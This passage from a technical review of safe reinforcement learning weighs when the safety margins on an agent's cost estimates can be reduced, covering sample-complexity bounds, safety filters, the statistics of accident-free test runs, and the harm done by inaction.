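ORAC needs the least preparation. It requires critics whose estimates differ for unfamiliar actions, and a setting where high costs during training are acceptable, such as a simulator. COX-Q can limit those costs without a fallback or a model of the environment, but its limit is reliable only once its critics are accurate, so it is weakest at the start of training.

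SOOPER can be safe from the first episode even if its average prediction is wrong, provided that the truth lies within its range of uncertainty. Disagreement in an ensemble doesn't guarantee that it does, since networks trained on the same data can share an error. But the prediction task is easier for SOOPER's networks than for cost critics, because they train on observed next states. Their targets therefore contain none of their own predictions and don't change with the policy. Their disagreement should track missing data more closely than that of cost critics, although Wendl and colleagues did not compare it with visit counts.

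A safe fallback may be hard to find. The race car had one because a simulator was available, but the navigation agents of Li and colleagues started above the cost limit and had nothing safer to switch to. In traffic, even stopping can be dangerous. To control costs before the critics become reliable, Li and colleagues suggest combining their exploration rule with a learned model, or with a method that calculates which states the agent can still safely leave.

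## When less caution leaves safety unchanged

A learner that lowers its cost estimates may earn more reward and still stay within budget. The claim that it will do so rests on four premises:

1. The estimate exceeds the true cost.
2. Some policy that the estimate rules out is within budget and earns more than the learner's current policy.
3. After the reduction, the estimate is still at least as high as the true cost for every policy the learner may reach.
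4. The designers measure violations well enough to notice a change.

The claim follows from premises 1 to 3 if caution is reduced enough to allow the better policy and the learner finds that policy. Premise 4 makes it possible to check the claim.

### Is the estimate too high, and does it hide anything better?

Gao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found that some standard algorithms underestimate cost, and lowering those estimates further would only add violations. On navigation tasks, Li and colleagues found that their critics underestimated cost early in training, but that the error then shrank towards zero. The same agent may therefore need a safety margin at the start of training but not at the end.

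To find out whether the safety margin rules out a better policy, a designer has to retrain the agent with a smaller margin. This is safe in a simulator but risky on a real robot.

Even if the estimate is too high, there may be little to gain. Let ζ be the difference between the budget and the true cost of the safest policy. Suppose a learner adds the same margin b to every policy's cost. It could still follow the best feasible policy most of the time and the safest policy in a share b/ζ of episodes, which lowers its cost by at least the b it needs. The reward it gives up is therefore at most

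(b/ζ) × (best feasible reward − safest policy's reward)

The courier robot that chose between the park, the tunnel and the bridge had a budget of 10. Its safest route, the park, cost 4, so ζ is 6. The park earned a reward of 4, and the best feasible reward was 9.4. A margin of 3 is half of ζ, so it could give up at most half the difference between those rewards, or 2.7. The actual loss was 2.4. If the safest policy earns almost as much as the best one, removing a uniform margin gains almost nothing. If ζ is small, even a small margin can give up a lot of reward. The formula doesn't cover margins that differ between policies.

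### A reduction that goes too far

Suppose now that the bridge has a true cost of 20 instead of 14 and earns 11. The park still earns 4 at a cost of 4, and the tunnel earns 9 at a cost of 9. The robot's initial cost estimates are 3 too high for the park and the tunnel and correct for the bridge.

| Change to the estimates | Park, tunnel, bridge | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 12, 20 | 7.0 | 7 |
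| 3 off every route | 4, 9, 17 | 9.25 | 10.375 |
| 3 off the park and the tunnel | 4, 9, 20 | 9.18 | 10 |

If the cost estimate for every route is lowered by 3, the robot's estimates allow it to take the bridge in one episode out of eight. Its true cost is then 10.375, which exceeds the budget. If every estimate except the bridge's is lowered, the robot keeps nearly all the extra reward and stays within budget.

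A single cut to all three cost estimates fails because their errors differ. Agents also seek out actions whose costs are underestimated, so a learner with thousands of options is likely to find the ones for which the cut was too large. The premise is slightly stricter than necessary, since underestimating a route's cost does no harm if the learner still has no reason to use that route.

If λ depends on the cost observed in finished episodes, the excess of 0.375 exposes the mistake and raises λ until the robot crosses the bridge in only one episode out of eleven. This works well when cost consists of frequent small events, such as seconds of speeding, but rare serious accidents would be corrected for only after they had caused harm.

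It is better to shrink the estimate only as far as the data allow, as Wendl and colleagues do in SOOPER. SOOPER never restores a model that the data have ruled out, so the worst plausible cost never rises. It also stays at or above the true cost unless SOOPER mistakenly rules out the true model. Under the assumptions described earlier, the probability of such a mistake is at most δ, which the designer chooses.

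### The price of a strict guarantee

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) worked out how much data a learner needs before it can safely do without most of its margin, for problems with S states and A actions. The learner is given the rewards and costs, which lie between 0 and 1 per step, but not the probabilities of moving between states. It can use a simulator to sample a next state after any action in any state. With high probability, it must return a policy whose discounted reward is within ε of the best feasible policy's.

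| Requirement for the returned policy | Samples needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Expected cost at most ε above the budget | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Expected cost within the budget | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |

The first figure is the same as for an unconstrained problem. The second is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). With γ = 0.99, a discounted budget of 2.5 and a safest policy with zero cost, ζ is 2.5 and the factor is 1,600. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

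The extra factor follows from the mixing argument above. To guarantee that the policy is within budget, the learner has to tighten the budget by a margin that covers its estimation error. Total discounted reward can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), so a margin of b may reduce it by as much as b/(ζ(1 − γ)). To keep that loss to at most ε, both the margin and the error in the cost estimate must be at most ε(1 − γ)ζ. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing the error to (1 − γ)ζ times its size takes 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times as many samples.

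With enough data, the margin can be tiny. The theorem uses a twentieth of ε(1 − γ)ζ, which is about 0.006 for ε = 5 and the figures above. An error of only 0.1 in the cost estimate can wrongly exclude the best policy and give up 4 of a possible 100 units of reward. But a designer who lacks the data can't choose a smaller margin and keep the guarantee. In the worst case, the learner must either risk a violation or accept a larger loss of reward.

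The theorem assumes a finite table and a free simulator, and "within the budget" refers to the average cost of the finished policy, so it does not rule out single accidents. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) extends the comparison to agents that must collect their own data in episodes of H steps, and finds that strict feasibility multiplies the data requirement by H²/ζ². *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also tightens the constraint to rule out violations, and the number of samples again grows with 1/ζ². With several constraints, as in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), ζ is the most room that a single policy can leave under all the limits at once, so adding a constraint can make ζ smaller but never larger.

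Some researchers would allow no cost at all. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that if an unsafe state means a wrecked robot or a road accident, any positive budget permits some violations and sets an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. But with a budget of zero, ζ is also zero, because no policy can cost less than zero, and the bound of Vaswani and colleagues becomes infinite. A pessimistic critic has a similar problem, because adding any positive amount to every estimate would rule out every policy. An agent with a zero budget needs some other way to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

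### Filters that block only what they must

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ask whether a safety filter has to lower the reward an agent can reach. They require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be zero. Their safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter allows any action that is certain to keep the agent in this set and replaces any other action with one that is.

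The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The safe set is closed and contains at least one state (the theorem also needs some technical conditions on the spaces of states and actions).
- Every episode starts inside it.
- The environment's behaviour and the rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists, and it doesn't change over time either.

Under these assumptions, the agent never fails, even during training. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place. If the trained policy's reward is within ε of the best possible with the filter, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never fails. This is because the filter lets every safe action through, so it doesn't rule out any policy that never fails.

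The theorem's comparison is with policies that never fail, whereas a cost budget may allow some failures. A robot that falls on one ramp crossing in twenty could be well within its budget, but a perfect filter would keep it off the ramp. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that block too much, which is where excess caution arises. Finally, it holds only for bounded disturbances. Under the normally distributed disturbances that Wendl and colleagues assume, a robot could in principle land in any state after any action, so no action would be certain to be safe.

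Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, with five training runs for each method. The car drove to a goal among four pillars in one task and circled quickly inside a square wall in another. One filter used a learned estimate of how safe each state was. The other simulated the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. The car using the simulating filter never hit anything during training. The car using the learned estimate had some collisions, but fewer than it had under two methods without a filter.

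Both filtered agents earned at least as much as the unfiltered ones. On the circling task, the car with the simulating filter earned the most and was the safest. More accurate knowledge of what was dangerous improved both safety and reward, which changing the margin on the learned estimate might not have done. But the simulating filter needed a simulator and a state known to be safe, which here was standing still.

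Filters can also slow learning. If a filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, many different proposals lead to the same action and the same reward, so the agent gets little guidance on which proposal to prefer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and cites reports that it hurts performance. A common remedy is to penalize the distance between the proposed and executed actions. This slowdown is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the reward an agent can eventually reach.

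### What test runs can reveal

Suppose a designer reduces a margin, runs the robot ten times and sees no accident. If the true accident rate is p, the chance of no accident in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without an accident | Upper limit on the accident rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
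| 128 | 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

Ten clean runs are therefore consistent with an accident on one run in four. For more than 30 runs, 3/n approximates the limit well. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation for medical trials that record no harm. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and for how long, and the same question applies to a robot whose sensors miss light collisions. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that works for other confidence levels. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit after ten clean runs rises to 37 per cent.

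Detecting a change takes even more runs. A designer needs about 2,300 runs with each of the old and new margins to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the accident rate from 1 to 2 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent takes about 23,500 runs with each margin.

Bethell and colleagues tested their trained agents ten times per task. Their method adds pessimism only where the critic is uncertain, and its average cost was over budget on four of six tasks. On CarGoal1, a navigation task with a budget of 1, it averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 2.10, while an older method with a pessimistic critic averaged 2.00 with a standard deviation of 6.00. Costs can't be negative, so each agent must have had nine runs with no cost. In the tenth, the agent trained with the newer method incurred a cost of 7 and the other a cost of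 20, so whether each average met the budget depended on that one run.

The formula also applies to training runs. Li and colleagues used one run in their driving tests, and a single safe run rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent for future runs. Wendl and colleagues and Oh and colleagues each used five, which, if all are safe, rule out failure rates above 45 per cent. Both of these groups also have a theorem to support their methods, but most methods for reducing caution have none.

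### Averages, simulators and changed conditions

More runs don't reveal harm if the measure lets low-cost episodes cancel out high-cost ones. Suppose an agent's expected cost alternates between 5 and 15 from one episode to the next, under a budget of 10. Over 1,000 episodes, the differences from the budget add up to zero, but the excesses alone add up to 2,500. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls the first total soft violation and the second hard violation, and notes that hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes while soft violation stays at zero.

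Even hard violation counts only expected costs, so it can miss rare disasters. Tests can miss them too. Wendl and colleagues estimate each policy's cost from 128 simulated runs. If one run in 200 ended in disaster, more than half of such batches would contain no disasters.

A simulator makes large samples easy to collect, but they measure risk in the simulator, which can differ from risk on real roads. If 2 per cent of real trips are on wet roads, and wet roads cause an accident on one in ten of those trips, a simulator that leaves them out will understate the accident rate by 0.2 percentage points, even over a million trips. A simulator can also overstate the risk. In the overtaking tests of Li and colleagues, other cars changed lanes instantly and without signalling, which made some collisions very hard to avoid. An agent might have fewer collisions among real drivers, who usually give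 some warning.

Conditions may also change after testing. If the cost of every route rises by 10 per cent, a robot that used 7 of its budget of 10 now uses 7.7, while one that used all 10 now uses 11. Unused budget can therefore protect against such changes. But a margin based on disagreement between critics is a poor way to provide that protection, because it tends to shrink as training data accumulate, whether or not conditions are about to change. A designer who expects roads to get worse can lower the budget or train the agent on worse roads, and then knows how much protection it has.

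### When the possible harm is severe

A smaller margin can add more harm than the extra reward makes up for, even when the agent stays within budget. When the courier robot with exact estimates went from a cost of 7 to 10, it gained 2.4 units of reward, or 0.8 per unit of added cost. If each unit of cost does more harm than 0.8 units of reward can make up for, the more cautious behavior was better and the budget was too high.

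For a single severe harm, let g be the reward gained per trip, Δp the increase in the probability of the harm, and H its size in the same units as reward. The reduction pays only if

g > Δp × H

If a delivery company earns 2 more per trip by reducing caution and each accident costs 1,000,000, the reduction is profitable only when it adds fewer than two accidents per million trips.

Testing can rarely show that a reduction in caution is worth the added risk. After n trips without an accident, the accident rate is below about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, and the increase caused by the reduction can't be larger than the whole rate. If an accident does harm H and the reduction gains g per trip, the company therefore needs more than 3H/g accident-free trips to show that the gain outweighs the added harm. Here that is 1.5 million trips, but it would be 1,500 if H were only 1,000. Two thousand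 accident-free trips can justify a reduction only when H is less than about 670 times g.

The best argument for keeping a margin that looks wasteful is that if the harm is large enough, nobody can run enough tests to show that a smaller margin is worth it. The reward lost to caution may also be small compared with the harm. But this doesn't justify a margin everywhere. In the courier example, almost all the gain came from correcting the estimates for the park and the tunnel, which were familiar to the robot. Staying cautious about the bridge would reduce its reward by 0.07 units.

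Ray and colleagues separated cost from reward because nobody can work out the right exchange rate between them beforehand. The break-even rule reintroduces an exchange rate, but a rough one is enough. A designer who knows that H is at least a million times g can already rule out most reductions in caution. The rule also treats one loss of 1,000,000 as no worse than a million losses of 1. A company that would not survive the large loss should demand more than break-even, especially if thousands of its vehicles share one policy and therefore make the same mistakes.

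### When inaction does harm

The rule above counts only the harm that a bolder agent might cause. A passive agent can do harm too, for example by stopping in traffic or delivering medicine late. If less caution lowers the probability of such a harm by Δq, and its size is I, the reduction pays when

g + Δq × I > Δp × H

Suppose a robot carries medicine, and each late delivery does 100 units of harm. A smaller safety margin prevents five late deliveries in every 100 trips but adds one accident, which does 10,000 units of harm, in every 10,000 trips. On average, the smaller margin prevents 5 units of harm per trip and adds 1, so it is worthwhile even if the robot gains no extra reward.

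Safety scores often don't show whether an agent completes its task. On CarButton2, where a car has to press the right button, an agent with an ordinary safety critic incurred no cost in any of Bethell and colleagues' ten test runs, but it never completed the task. An agent with a deliberately pessimistic critic completed the task in eight runs, at an average cost of 14.1 against a budget of 5. Measured by cost alone, the first agent was safer. Collision counts would likewise leave out the 887 timeouts of ORAC's car in the overtaking tests.

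If inaction is harmful, the designer can include it in the cost. A car that blocks a junction would then use up its budget by waiting, so the agent would have to weigh waiting against the risk of moving. A filter like the one Oh and colleagues used could also no longer treat stopping as a safe state. The agent may then have no low-cost policy to fall back on, which makes ζ smaller. By the result of Vaswani and colleagues, it would then need more data before anyone could guarantee that it stays within budget.
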